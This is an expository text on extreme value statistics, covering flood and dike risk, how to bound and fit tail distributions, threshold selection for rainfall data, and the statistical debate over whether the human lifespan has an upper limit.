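The same arithmetic applies to dikes. If the calculation for a dike has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, the dike can meet the strictest Dutch standard, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of flooding per year, only if its yearly chance of flooding would still be below 1 in 10,000 when the calculation is wrong.

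Ord and colleagues accept that an error can also mean the risk is lower than calculated, but they argue that when the calculated probability is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. Even at 1 in 10,000, an error can raise the risk much more than it can lower it. Suppose a dike's estimated flood probability is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 10% chance that the model behind the estimate is wrong. If the flood is impossible when the model is wrong, the total probability falls only to 1 in 11,000, but if the flood's probability in that case is 1 in 500, the total rises to 1 in 3,400.

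Choosing a value for P(X given not A) is a harder problem, because nobody knows what it should be. In the one-in-a-billion example, reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total to 2 in a billion, only twice the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that very little is known about the right value for the Large Hadron Collider. So the correction shows that the original figure is too precise, but it replaces that figure with one that depends on a guess.

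They also consider whether the argument proves too much, since no one can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply, again by comparing likelihoods, that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, which means the two risks cancel out. Their remedy is to add independent arguments, because a disaster could then happen only if all of them were wrong. For tail estimates, flood marks or a physical model could provide such a check if they do not share the gauge's errors.

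### The largest probability that a convex tail allows

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that the density f (the area under its curve gives probabilities) is convex beyond a cut-off a, rather than choosing a formula for the tail. Convexity means that the curve falls ever less steeply and has no bumps, as is true of all the usual textbook distributions far enough out. They then look for the largest probability an event could have under any such tail.

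The data supply three numbers at the cut-off: the probability β of exceeding it, the height h of the density there, and the steepness s with which the density is falling. To bound the probability of a value between c and d, Lam and Mottet maximise the area under f between c and d, subject to these conditions:

- the total area beyond a is β
- f starts at height h, with a slope no steeper than −s
- f is convex and never negative

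There are infinitely many such curves, but the problem reduces to a short search:

1. As x increases, the slope of a convex density rises from −s or above towards zero. The quantity 1 + f′(a + z)/s therefore rises to 1 as z increases, just like the cumulative distribution function of some nonnegative variable Z.
2. The conditions on f now fix two averages: Z has mean h/s and mean square 2β/s. The area to maximise becomes the average of a known function of Z.
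3. A distribution of Z with only two possible values reaches the maximum, or comes as close to it as one likes. The corresponding density consists of two straight segments and is zero after that.
4. Choosing the smaller value fixes the larger one and both of their probabilities. A computer only has to try smaller values between 0 and h/s.

In practice the analyst estimates β, h and s with confidence limits, and the search covers all the values within them.

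Lam and Mottet tested the method on 200 values from a lognormal distribution, none of them between 4 and 5. The true probability of that interval was 0.0021. With a cut-off of 3.1, the 95% worst-case bound was 0.0088, so the method allowed any probability from zero to about four times the true one. A generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) fitted above 1.8 gave a much narrower 95% interval, from −0.0009 to 0.0011, which did not contain the true probability. Lam and Mottet then repeated the experiment with 100 new samples.

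| Interval | True probability | Average worst-case bound | Coverage of bound | Average GPD upper limit | Coverage of GPD interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.0021 | 0.0103 | 94% | 0.0039 | 62% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.00012 | 0.0043 | 100% | 0.00055 | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.0000035 | 0.0023 | 100% | 0.00010 | 37% |

The bound almost always held, but it grew from 5 times the true value in the nearest interval to about 660 times in the furthest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GPD because a sample of 200 has only about 24 values above 1.8, and because Lam and Mottet used symmetric delta-method intervals, which Belzile and Davison warn against.

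Using a looser bound can be expensive. Lam and Mottet also priced a contract covering the part of a fire loss between 50 and 200 million Danish kroner, using 2,156 recorded fires, of which only seven exceeded 50 million. Their upper bound for the average payout per fire was 1.99 million kroner, compared with an upper limit of 0.23 million from the GPD. They recommend the GPD for estimating the order of magnitude and the worst-case bound for a guarantee.

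For exceedance probabilities, which dike builders need, the method does even worse. If the density falls from the cut-off along the steepest line allowed, the area under that line is h²/(2s). The rest of the probability can lie in a very low, very long strip that reaches as far out as one likes. It follows from their formula that for every level c more than h/s above the cut-off,

largest P(X > c) = β − h²/(2s)

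The level c does not appear on the right-hand side. If the density near the cut-off is that of an exponential tail with an average excess of 20 cm, the bound equals β/2. For a cut-off with a 10% probability of being exceeded each year, the bound is 5% for every level more than 20 cm higher, whether 1 metre higher or 10. Like the 3/n rule, the bound cannot show how much an extra metre of dike would reduce the probability of flooding.

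The worst case also depends on the assumption of convexity, which rules out bumps. Occasional hurricane floods well above the usual snowmelt floods would produce a bump, so the guarantee could fail in the situation Klemeš described.

### Choosing without a tail probability

The hydrologists Slack, Wallis and Matalas held that the choice of model matters only insofar as "different choices lead to different designs", a test Klemeš endorsed. A planner can apply it by comparing options under several possible tails of the distribution instead of estimating one.

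Suppose a dike at the invented tide gauge stands 169 cm above the threshold, and the same money could either raise it by 50 cm or pay for inner dikes and raised ground that reduce the damage from any flood by 80%. The table shows how much each option would reduce the average yearly loss if every flood over the dike caused the same damage. The scale changes with the shape so that each tail fits the gauge data.

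| Shape parameter ξ | Raising the dike divides the loss by | Limiting the damage divides the loss by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.32 | 2 | 5 |

At the best estimate of 0.1, the options are nearly equal. A planner who shared Taleb's priorities would limit the damage, because the benefit of doing so does not depend on the tail. If the inner works reduced the damage by only 40%, they would divide the loss by less than 2, and raising the dike would be better at all three shapes, so the planner could choose without deciding which shape is right.

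But the precautionary choice depends on considering values up to 0.32 and none higher. That figure is the upper end of a 95% interval from a fitted GPD, so the planner still relies on the tail model to judge which dangers are plausible. If the planner allowed every convex tail, the extra 50 cm might achieve almost nothing.

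## Whether the observed data already follow the limiting form

An analyst has to fit the GPD at a threshold low enough to leave some data above it. Defenders of extrapolation assume that the data above this threshold already follow the limiting form. Klemeš saw no reason to accept this, and advocates of using outside information doubt that it can be shown from a single gauge's record.

Lowering the threshold reduces sampling error but may add bias. In the Padova summer rainfall series, 663 daily totals exceed 13.6 mm and 34 exceed 53.1 mm. For a shape parameter near 0.08, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.04 at the lower threshold and 0.19 at the higher one. But one daily total in five exceeds 13.6 mm, so most of those days are merely wet, and their totals may follow a different pattern from those of the storms that concern engineers.

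Analysts usually choose the threshold by plotting the shape estimate against it and taking the lowest threshold above which the estimate looks steady. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2016), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, applied this method to the wave heights of 628 North Sea storms. Judging the plot by eye led to a threshold that about 30% of the storms exceeded, while a formal test at the 5% level led to a very low one.

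### A better fit with the wrong shape

Below the limit, a GPD can fit well with a shape that differs from the limiting one. Statisticians call this the penultimate approximation. It starts from the reciprocal hazard, which is the probability of exceeding a level divided by the density there:

r(y) = [1 − F(y)]/f(y)

For an exact GPD, r(y) is a straight line with slope ξ. For most other distributions, the slope changes with y and reaches ξ only in the limit. The slope at the threshold, r′(u), is called the penultimate shape. Richard Smith showed in 1987 that a GPD with this shape is closer to the true distribution of the excesses than one with the limiting shape.

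For the Gaussian, the penultimate shape is r′(u) = u · r(u) − 1, and the limiting shape is zero. At the level that one value in ten exceeds, u is 1.28 standard deviations and r(u) is 0.570, so the penultimate shape is −0.27. At the level that one value in a million exceeds, it is still about −0.04. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* quotes R. A. Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett's 1928 remark that the normal distribution approaches its limit with "extreme slowness".

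In their review of threshold choice, Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD to ten million Gaussian exceedances at each of three thresholds. The fitted shape parameters were −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088 for the thresholds that 10%, 5% and 1% of values exceed, respectively. All three are closer to zero than the penultimate shapes, because the fit covers the whole range above the threshold, but none is near zero.

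The table shows how the shape affects an extrapolated level. All levels are in standard deviations, and 10% of values exceed the threshold. The fitted GPD has a shape of −0.123 and a best-fitting scale of about 0.53. The exponential tail has the correct limiting shape of zero and the scale that best fits the same data.

| Exceedance probability | True level | Fitted GPD | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
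| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.14 | 3.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 3.74 | 4.55 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 4.53 | 6.73 |

An analyst who knew the limiting shape and imposed it would do much worse than one who estimated a wrong shape from the data. But the fitted GPD has an endpoint at about 5.6 standard deviations, while the Gaussian has none. The fitted probability of exceeding the true one-in-a-million level is only about a seventh of the real one, and beyond the endpoint it is zero. With ten million exceedances, the confidence interval would be extremely narrow, and far enough into the tail it would exclude the true value.

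The error can also go the other way. For the lognormal distribution, whose limiting shape is again zero, the fitted shape at the same threshold is 0.26. The fitted GPD estimates the 1-in-1,000 level to within 1% of its true value, whereas fixing the shape at zero gives only 59% of the true value. At the 1-in-1,000,000 level, however, the fitted GPD's estimate is about a third too high. In their earlier paper on risk measures, Belzile and Davison call bias inevitable in extrapolations far beyond the data, because the stability that justifies them holds exactly only in the limit.

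Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis found the same effect in their model of daily rainfall, where a GEV with a positive shape fitted the maxima even though their limiting shape is zero. The effect also occurs in a Weibull distribution with exponent 0.75, which has a limiting shape of zero. Its fitted shape is 0.11 at a threshold that 20% of values exceed, and still 0.05 at a threshold that 1% exceed.

*Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* argues on these grounds against fitting a heavy-tailed limit to rainfall. A year has too few wet days for its maximum to reach the limiting form, since the maxima of Weibull variables may be far from it even with a million values per block. The paper instead raises each daily total to the power w, the Weibull exponent, which makes the totals exponential, so their maxima converge very fast. In artificial series of 50 yearly maxima,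 with Weibull parameters that varied from year to year, the heavy-tailed fit systematically overestimated rainfall levels for return periods of up to 1,000 years, while the new method did not. But the artificial rain was generated from Weibull distributions, so the test could not show what happens if real storms don't follow them.

### Why nobody can measure the speed of convergence

If an analyst knew how fast the shape approaches its limit, it would be possible to correct the bias. Let t be the reciprocal of the probability of exceeding the threshold, and ξ_t the penultimate shape there. The remaining distance to the limit is

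A(t) = ξ_t − ξ

A common assumption is that A(t) = β · t^ρ, with ρ negative. Making exceedances ten times rarer then reduces the distance from the limiting form tenfold if ρ is −1, but only about threefold if ρ is −0.5. For Gaussian data, the distance shrinks more slowly than any such power.

The best number of exceedances for Hill's estimator depends heavily on ρ. For a standard class of heavy-tailed distributions and n observations, it is

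k = [(1 − ρ)² · n^(−2ρ) / (−2ρβ²)]^(1/(1 − 2ρ))

With 2,000 observations and β = 1, the formula gives 67 exceedances if ρ is −0.5, 200 if it is −1, and about 510 if it is −2.

To estimate ρ, an analyst has to compare shape estimates at different thresholds, and those estimates are already uncertain. For Gaussian data, the fitted shape changes by only 0.035 between the threshold that 10% of values exceed and the one that 1% exceed. Detecting a change of that size at two standard errors would take roughly 2,500 exceedances of the higher threshold, or about 700 years of independent daily values. Even then, the analyst would know only that the shape was still changing and could not tell what value it would approach.

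Belzile and Davison conclude that these second-order quantities are too hard to estimate to be useful in data analysis. Methods that set ρ to −1 tend to be more stable than those that estimate it, even though −1 is usually wrong.

### More than 40 ways to choose a threshold

Their review covers more than 40 selection procedures. Some look for stable parameter estimates, some test how well the GPD fits, and some extend the GPD to less extreme values as well. Another large group is semiparametric. These methods assume only that the tail is roughly a power law, and mostly combine Hill's estimator with Weissman's formula.

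To compare the procedures, Belzile and Davison simulated data from 16 distributions, including the exponential, the lognormal, the very heavy-tailed Cauchy and several built to converge slowly. In the main experiment, they applied 18 procedures to samples of 2,000 values. The candidate thresholds ranged from the level that 20% of the values exceeded to the level that 2% exceeded. The goal was to estimate the 0.999 quantile, the level that one value in 1,000 exceeds. For comparison, they included an "oracle", which used the true answer to pick the best available threshold.

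No procedure was best for every distribution. The typical error was between 1.3 and 5.4 times the oracle's. For a given distribution, most procedures did about equally well, partly because many of them repeatedly chose the lowest threshold available. One of the better performers failed to return any threshold a third of the time. In a second experiment with 21 semiparametric procedures, again none was clearly best, and some were erratic or very slow.

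For this target, bias from a low threshold was usually small. With a million exceedances of the lowest threshold, the estimated quantile was within 4% of the true value for nine of the 11 distributions that lack an exact GPD tail, and 7% and 11% too high for the other two. These results are reassuring for moderate extrapolation, but they provide little evidence about the 10,000-year levels that dike builders need. The target is the 0.999 quantile, which lies at the edge of the data because a sample of 2,000 contains on average two values above it. For summer rainfall in Padova, it would be roughly the 42-year level.

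*Detected changes in precipitation extremes at their native scales* (2019) gives a similar warning for block maxima. In its simulations, block size hardly affected the bias for return periods within the range of the data, up to about 50 years, but the fitted GEV could still overestimate or underestimate the upper tail.

### Summer rainfall in Padova

Belzile and Davison then applied most of the procedures to the Padova series, which runs from 1878 to 2016. The 14 parametric procedures gave estimates of the 100-year level between 108 and 125 mm. The 21 semiparametric estimates ranged from 48 to 348 mm, and 14 of them were above the highest parametric estimate. The table gives a selection.

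| How the method estimates the tail | Threshold (mm) | Exceedances | Shape | 100-year level (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPD, maximum likelihood | 13.6 | 663 | 0.08 | 110 |
| GPD, maximum likelihood | 37.9 | 100 | 0.24 | 125 |
| GPD, maximum likelihood | 53.1 | 34 | 0.09 | 117 |
| Hill and Weissman | 43.5 | 62 | 0.29 | 132 |
| Hill and Weissman | 24.2 | 297 | 0.37 | 180 |
| Hill and Weissman | 16.0 | 548 | 0.51 | 348 |
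| Another shape estimator with Weissman | 13.5 | 665 | 0.21 | 48 |

The disagreement comes mainly from the shape estimate. Hill's estimator treats the tail as an exact power law from the threshold upwards, but a GPD is an exact power law only if its scale equals ξ times the threshold. For Padova, at a threshold of 13.6 mm, that product is about 1 mm, while the fitted scale is about 12 mm. The rainfall distribution falls off locally like a power law whose shape is nearly 0.9 just above the threshold, about 0.3 at 50 mm and about 0.2 at 100 mm. Hill's estimator averages over the exceedances, most of which lie near the threshold, so it gives 0.51 at a threshold of 16 mm. Weissman's formula then uses that shape for the whole extrapolation and gives 348 mm, more than twice the largest total in the series.

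The estimate of 48 mm is even easier to dismiss, since about 45 totals in 139 summers exceeded that level. Its procedure measures the shape in another way, which makes some sense for a GPD, but then puts the result into a formula meant for pure power laws. A second procedure with the same mismatch gave 70 mm, and in the simulations it systematically underestimated return levels. Another method kept only one exceedance and still gave a plausible 107 mm, but in the simulations it returned no valid threshold about 80% of the time, so the plausible estimate here is little evidence that the method works.

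The parametric estimates of the 100-year level agree largely because that level falls within the range of the 139 summers on record. Only one total exceeded 117.6 mm, and any curve that fits the largest observations has to pass close to that value. But when extended to 10,000 years, the fit with a shape parameter of 0.08 gives about 220 mm, and the one with a shape parameter of 0.24 gives about 400 mm.

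### Models that avoid the choice

Belzile and Davison ask whether the search for a threshold is misguided. In most data, ordinary values shade gradually into extreme ones, so no correct threshold exists.

One response is to average over many thresholds. Northrop and colleagues leave out each observation in turn, predict it from the rest at every candidate threshold, and score the predictions at high levels. Thresholds that predict better receive more weight in the final estimate. For Padova this gives 119 mm, and in the simulations it was competitive for all 16 distributions. However, the weights in the simulations were close to uniform, which suggests that the samples provided little evidence for preferring one threshold over another. The scores also depend only on observed values, so a threshold can score well and still extrapolate badly.

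Another response is to extend the GPD. If G(x) is the GPD probability that an excess is no greater than x, one extended model replaces it with G(x)^κ. When κ is 1, this is the ordinary GPD. Other values change the curve near the threshold but not its limiting shape, so the analyst can use a lower threshold and more data. However, a change in κ can partly offset a change in ξ, so their estimates are strongly correlated and both become much more uncertain. The uncertainty of return levels increases less. For Padova, these models gave almost the same 100-year levels as the GPD, with somewhat higher upper limits.

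Splicing models join one curve for the ordinary values to a GPD for the tail, with the threshold estimated as a parameter. This accounts for uncertainty about the threshold, but a poor fit to the ordinary values can distort the tail. The estimated shape of the Padova tail was 0.08 with a Weibull curve below the threshold and 0.16 with a gamma curve, though neither curve described the ordinary rainfall adequately. Belzile and Davison doubt that the benefits of models designed to avoid the threshold justify the extra uncertainty. The Padova results support this view for levels near the edge of the record, but for the 10,000-year level, a wider interval may better reflect how uncertain the estimate is.

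### When the largest events have another cause

In the examples so far, the shape has drifted smoothly towards its limit, but it can jump when events have mixed causes, like the snowmelt and hurricane floods in Klemeš's example. Rain can come from fronts, convective cells, atmospheric rivers or tropical cyclones. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) notes that these differ greatly in amount, duration and frequency. It models each as a separate Poisson process and adds up the rates.

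Suppose that ordinary storms exceed a threshold at some harbour twice a year, with exponential excesses averaging 10 cm, and that cyclones exceed it once in 50 years, with excesses averaging 50 cm. The yearly rate of excesses above x cm is then

2 · exp(−x/10) + 0.02 · exp(−x/50)

With ordinary storms alone, the 10,000-year level would be 99 cm above the threshold, but cyclones raise it to 265 cm. Cyclones cause most of the events above 58 cm, but the sea gets that high only about once in 80 years. An analyst who wanted 50 exceedances of a threshold above which cyclones dominate would therefore need about 4,000 years of data.

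Real data can behave this way. In *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, Süveges and Davison (2010) studied daily rainfall at Maiquetía from December to April. Using a test they developed to check whether the timing of exceedances matches the theory, they found two acceptable thresholds, the 0.97 and 0.99 quantiles. Neither fit looked poor. The table shows what each fit implied for the 410 mm of December 1999.

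| Threshold quantile | Shape without December 1999 (standard error) | Return period without December 1999 | Return period with December 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.27 (0.14) | 600 years | 65 years |
| 0.99 | −0.03 (0.14) | 30 million years | 300 years |

In theory the higher threshold should be closer to the limit, but it gave a much worse answer. Süveges and Davison suggest that the rainfall mixes a frequent, light-tailed kind, which would dominate around the 0.99 quantile, with a rarer, heavy-tailed kind that usually brings smaller amounts but occasionally an enormous one. Raising the threshold would then remove most of the evidence about the heavy-tailed kind. Their later analysis, summarised in *Dragon-kings* (2012), sorted the rainfall events since 1961 into three types. Two of these types lasted a single day and had finite endpoints, and the three-day storm of December 1999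 belonged to neither.

This example counts against the advice to keep raising the threshold until the limit applies. That advice works when the record is long enough to contain many events of the most dangerous kind. In Paciorek and Cooley's simulated weather, fitting the four seasons separately and combining them gave almost the same 100,000-year rainfall as fitting the whole year, provided the threshold was high. They conclude that a high enough threshold excludes milder storms by itself. With a few decades of data, analysts can instead classify the storms and fit each kind separately, but the rarest kind may have only one or two events to fit.

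### What evidence could settle the matter

For a single record, the obvious check is whether the shape estimate stays the same as the threshold rises, but this check can be weak. In the Padova data, the shape estimates of 0.08 and 0.24 differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so the 139 summers are compatible with a constant shape, even though the two estimates imply very different 10,000-year levels. It would take about 300 summers for a difference of this size to reach two standard errors. A clear change in the shape estimate is good evidence that the lower threshold is too low, but an apparently steady estimate may only mean that there are too few data to detect a change.

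Long climate simulations allow a much stronger check. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) compares the GEV shape parameter estimated from yearly maxima with the one estimated from longer blocks. The two should agree if a year is a long enough block for the GEV to fit. For yearly maximum temperatures, the differences were centred on zero, although other results in the paper suggested that a year may sometimes be too short.

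In Paciorek and Cooley's simulations, whether the data already followed the limiting form depended on the variable. For temperature, fits to yearly maxima and to exceedances of every threshold they tried gave 1,000-year and 10,000-year levels very close to those found by direct counting. For rainfall, the GEV fitted to yearly maxima gave levels that were far too high, especially in the wettest places, and fits with low thresholds gave levels that were modestly too high. They also cite a study of 1,750 years from a regional climate model that found the same bias in fits to yearly rainfall maxima. If the simulated tails resemble the real ones, analysts have some reason to trust an ordinary fit to a temperature record and to expect a fit to a rainfall record to give levels that are too high.

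Neither check helps if a cause of extreme rainfall is missing from both the gauge record and the simulation. To identify such a cause, the analyst needs to know what produced the largest events in the region, including those before the record began. For Maiquetía, Belzile and Davison report that a station in the nearby coastal mountains recorded 529 mm during floods in February 1951, ten years before the daily series starts. Mountain totals are not directly comparable with those at an airport by the sea, but that figure was good reason to reject a return period of 30 million years for 410 mm.

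## Whether data can reveal an upper limit

When the estimated shape parameter is negative, the fitted tail has an upper limit. An analyst can then report a largest possible age, earthquake or rainfall that nobody has observed. If the shape estimate changes as the threshold rises, as it can with rainfall, whether there appears to be a limit may depend on the choice of threshold. The most extensive debate about such a limit concerns the human lifespan, where both sides have fitted the GPD to ages at death.

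### From a negative shape to a maximum age

For ages at death, the threshold u is an age and the endpoint ψ = u − σ/ξ is a maximum age. Demographers usually describe survival by the hazard, the rate at which people of a given age die. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) gives the hazard of the GPD at t years above the threshold as 1/(σ + ξt). The hazard is constant if ξ is zero and falls with age if ξ is positive. If ξ is negative, it rises to infinity at the endpoint, so nobody can live past that age.

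The endpoint is very sensitive to the shape when the shape is near zero. Robben and Kleinow (2026), in *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, give the derivative of the endpoint with respect to the shape as σ/ξ². Combining it with the variances of the GPD estimates gives, for k independent deaths,

SE(ψ) ≈ σ(1 + ξ) · √(1 + 2ξ) / (ξ² · √k)

Halving the shape parameter therefore roughly quadruples the standard error. The table gives the formula's results for 500 people who reach age 110, with a scale parameter of 1.5 years.

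| Shape parameter ξ | Maximum age | Standard error of the maximum (years) | Expected number reaching 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 117.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 125 | 5.4 | 9 |
| −0.05 | 140 | 24 | 13 |
| −0.02 | 185 | 161 | 16 |
| 0 | none | n/a | 18 |

With 500 deaths, the standard error of the shape is about 0.04, so an estimate of −0.05 is compatible with both a limit near age 120 and no limit. The evidence for a limit depends on whether 9, 13 or 18 people lived to 115. If the confidence interval for the shape includes zero, the interval for the maximum age has no upper end.

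### The dispute over a limit

Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in *Nature* in 2016 that human lifespan has a limit, based on the highest age at death reported each year. *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (Milholland, Dong and Vijg, 2018) restates their finding that this yearly maximum stopped rising in the mid-1990s and has since fluctuated around 115. They put the chance of a death above 125 in any one year below 1 in 10,000.

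Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, object that the pattern comes from combining countries whose records cover different years. The French and American data stop in 2003, for example, while those for England and Wales run from 1968 to 2006. The yearly number of deaths above 110 therefore varied greatly, reaching 42, and the highest age at death tends to be greater when there are more deaths. If survival beyond 110 is exponential with a mean of 1.35 years, the expected highest age among n deaths is 110 + 1.35 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). That is 115.8 for 42 deaths and 113.1 for five, so the expected maximum can fall by almost three years without any change in mortality. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, also blame varying sample sizes, along with rounding errors and a mistake in handling logarithms.

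Milholland and colleagues reply that the trend still weakens in England and Wales, and reverses in France, when each country is analysed separately. In France it went from a rise of 0.2 years per year to a fall of 0.3. But yearly maxima vary widely, and the French data cover only eight years before the supposed break and nine after it. Under the exponential model, the change is only about one and a half standard errors. Jeanne Calment's death in 1997, at a record 122 years and 164 days, also fell early in the second period, which tilts the later trend downwards.

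Rootzén and Zholud fitted the GPD to 566 validated lifetimes above 110 and found no evidence against a shape of zero (a constant hazard). They estimated that 47% of people survive each further year (95% interval 44–50%), whatever their age above 110, and called human life "unlimited but short". Milholland and colleagues correctly reply that failing to reject a constant hazard does not prove that the hazard is constant. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to detect a limit if there was one. *Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2020) estimates this by simulation for the Italian, French and international data combined. The test would have detected a limit of 125 years with probability 96%, one of 130 with probability 80% and one of 135 with probability 64%. The negative result is therefore fairly good evidence against a limit below 130,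 but weak evidence against a higher one.

Other statisticians used far more deaths and reached the opposite conclusion. Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan analysed about 285,000 Dutch people who died at 92 or older between 1986 and 2015, in *Limits to Human Life Span Through Extreme Value Theory* (2017, journal version 2019). They report "compelling statistical evidence" of a limit for both sexes and found no trend in it over the 30 years. Tilburg University announced estimated limits of 115.7 years for women and 114.1 for men, and said the true limits could be just above 120. Calment, who was French, lived longer than that.

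### How the way people enter a database creates false limits

Most databases of extreme ages include only people who died between two dates. This is a form of truncation, because anyone who died outside that window is missing and the analyst does not know how many there were.

Suppose that anyone who reaches 110 has a one-in-two chance of surviving each further year. A woman who turned 110 exactly one year before data collection ended appears in the data only if she died within that year. The women like her who appear lived on average 0.44 years past 110, compared with 1.44 years for everyone who reaches that age. The number of people reaching 110 rises every year, so many of those who could appear in the data turned 110 near the end of the collection period, and the longest-lived of them are missing. At the start of the period the bias goes the other way, since someone who turned 110 three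 years before collection began appears only if she survived to 113.

The correction divides the density of each lifetime by the probability of dying inside the window:

f(t) / [F(b) − F(a)]

where a and b are the shortest and longest times past the threshold that would have put that person in the database. When Rootzén and Zholud left out this correction, the Japanese data gave a limit of 116.0 years and the French data gave a heavy tail with no limit. With the correction, both countries were consistent with a constant hazard.

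A plot of age against birth year can also mislead. In the French data that Belzile and colleagues show, collection stopped at the end of 2017, so nobody born in 1910 can appear with an age of 108 or more. The highest age therefore falls for later birth years, as if lifespans were shrinking. Keeping only the birth years from which everybody has died does not remove the problem, because that choice depends on how long people lived.

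Belzile and colleagues make a related criticism of the Dutch study, which grouped people by year of death and did not correct for truncation. As the number of very old people grew, each year's deaths included too many from the younger end of the range, which biased the estimated lifespan downwards.

### A limit that recedes as the threshold rises

Correcting for truncation does not make the GPD suitable at 92 or 100. In the Dutch data, 97% of the people died at 101 or younger, so their deaths largely determine the fit. Mortality is still rising steeply at those ages, and a GPD can reproduce a rising hazard only if it has an endpoint.

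The Gompertz model shows how this produces a false limit. Benjamin Gompertz proposed in 1825 that the hazard grows by a constant percentage with each year of age, which describes adult mortality well. His model has no maximum age, because the hazard never becomes infinite. If the hazard at the threshold is h and grows at rate b, the reciprocal hazard there is 1/h and its slope is −b/h. A GPD that matches both values has its endpoint 1/b years above the threshold. With growth of about 10% a year, a threshold of 100 gives a limit of 110, and a threshold of 105 gives 115. Real fits use all the ages above the threshold, so their limits are higher, but they also rise with the threshold. This is the penultimate approximation from the previous section, which also gave Gaussian data a false endpoint.

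The French estimates in the 2020 paper by Belzile and colleagues show this drift. The maximum ages in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded estimates.

| Threshold age | Deaths | Shape (standard error) | Implied maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 9,835 | −0.06 (0.01) | 133 |
| 106 | 5,034 | −0.04 (0.01) | 146 |
| 108 | 1,210 | −0.02 (0.03) | 180 |
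| 109 | 550 | 0.02 (0.05) | none |
| 110 | 240 | 0.05 (0.07) | none |

The 2021 review combined data from Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and the International Database on Longevity, which covers several countries. It assumed one maximum age for everyone but let the other GPD parameter differ between datasets.

| Deaths above age | Estimated maximum age | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | about 135 | 131 to 143 |
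| 108 | about 147 | 133 to more than 180 |
| 110 | more than 180, if finite | 131 to no upper bound |

The interval widens for two reasons. Raising the threshold by one year removes about half of the remaining deaths, so raising it from 105 to 110 makes the standard error of the shape roughly six times as large. The shape estimate also moves towards zero, where a small change in it changes the endpoint greatly. The lower end of the interval hardly moves, because a limit much below 130 would conflict with the number of people who have lived past 115.

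Belzile and colleagues believe that the GPD's limiting form may apply only from about age 109, which makes the widest interval the most credible. Rootzén and Zholud co-wrote the review, so it is not neutral in their dispute. But the estimates also drift in the Dutch data, where the shape parameter rises steadily with the threshold age and appears to be positive at 107.

Robben and Kleinow have since made the strongest case for a limit. Their data on Belgian and Dutch residents from 1995 to 2022 included more than 20,000 lifetimes above 100 years, and they corrected for truncation and for people still alive. Their shape estimates were −0.135 for Belgium and −0.114 for the Netherlands, with intervals well below zero. They allowed the scale to vary with sex, household, marital status and origin, which gave each group its own limit. For Belgian-born widows, the estimated limit was 115.6 years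 for those in a care home or other institution and 120.7 years for those living alone.

The analysis still depends on a threshold of 100. Robben and Kleinow tried thresholds from 98 to 102 and found that the shape parameter rose slightly but stayed negative. Those thresholds are all well below the ages at which the French estimates reach zero. The group limits also show how fragile the endpoints are. In Belgium, changing a man's origin from native to non-Western, with everything else the same, raises his estimated limit by almost 19 years, to about 132. Robben and Kleinow warn that few people in that group reach such ages, but if the model were right, the limit for the whole population would be at least as high as the limit for any group in it.

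### Why simpler models look more certain

Replacing the GPD with an exponential or Gompertz model gives much narrower intervals for mortality at age 115 or 120. Belzile and colleagues compared all three models on 225 deaths above age 109 in England and Wales. The range of plausible hazards was very narrow for the exponential model, wider for the Gompertz and widest for the GPD.

The exponential and Gompertz models give narrower ranges than the GPD because they rule out more possibilities, as the exponential tail did for the invented tide gauge. The exponential model keeps the hazard constant and the Gompertz lets it rise but not fall, whereas the GPD allows either. Neither of the simpler models allows a maximum age, whatever its parameters. A good exponential fit is therefore no evidence against a limit of 150, because a GPD with that limit would fit almost equally well.

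The choice is also less certain than the narrow interval suggests. In England and Wales, a test against the GPD clearly rejects the exponential model for the 510 deaths above age 108 (p = 0.006) but not for the 225 above age 109 (p = 0.30). Mortality may level off at 109, or 225 deaths may be too few to detect a continued rise.

### The chance of living to 130

If the exponential model is right, surviving each year after 110 is like a coin toss. Belzile and colleagues put the probability at 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.53. For a 110-year-old to reach 130 takes 20 heads in a row:

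0.5^20 = 1/1,048,576

Using the ends of the interval instead gives 1 in 5.5 million and 1 in 330,000. Rootzén and Zholud estimated that if the number of people aged 110 or more kept growing exponentially, about 18,700 of them would die in Western Europe, North America and Japan between 2018 and 2042. Even then, the chance that any of them reached 130 would be only about 2%. A particular record can thus be very unlikely even under a model with no upper limit.

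Milholland and colleagues base their reply on this arithmetic. At the same even odds of surviving each year, a 110-year-old has just under a 1 in a trillion chance of reaching 150, which they consider practically zero. They propose the term "effective limit" for the age at which the chance of survival falls below a stated threshold. This removes much of the disagreement, since Rootzén and Zholud also expected the record for 2018–2042 to fall between 119 and 128.

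The two kinds of limit still differ, because a larger population would raise an effective limit but not a true endpoint. Under the coin-toss model, doubling the number of supercentenarians adds one year to the age that the longest-lived of them has a given small chance of reaching. An effective limit is a return level for human ages, so anyone who quotes one has to state the probability and the number of people it refers to.

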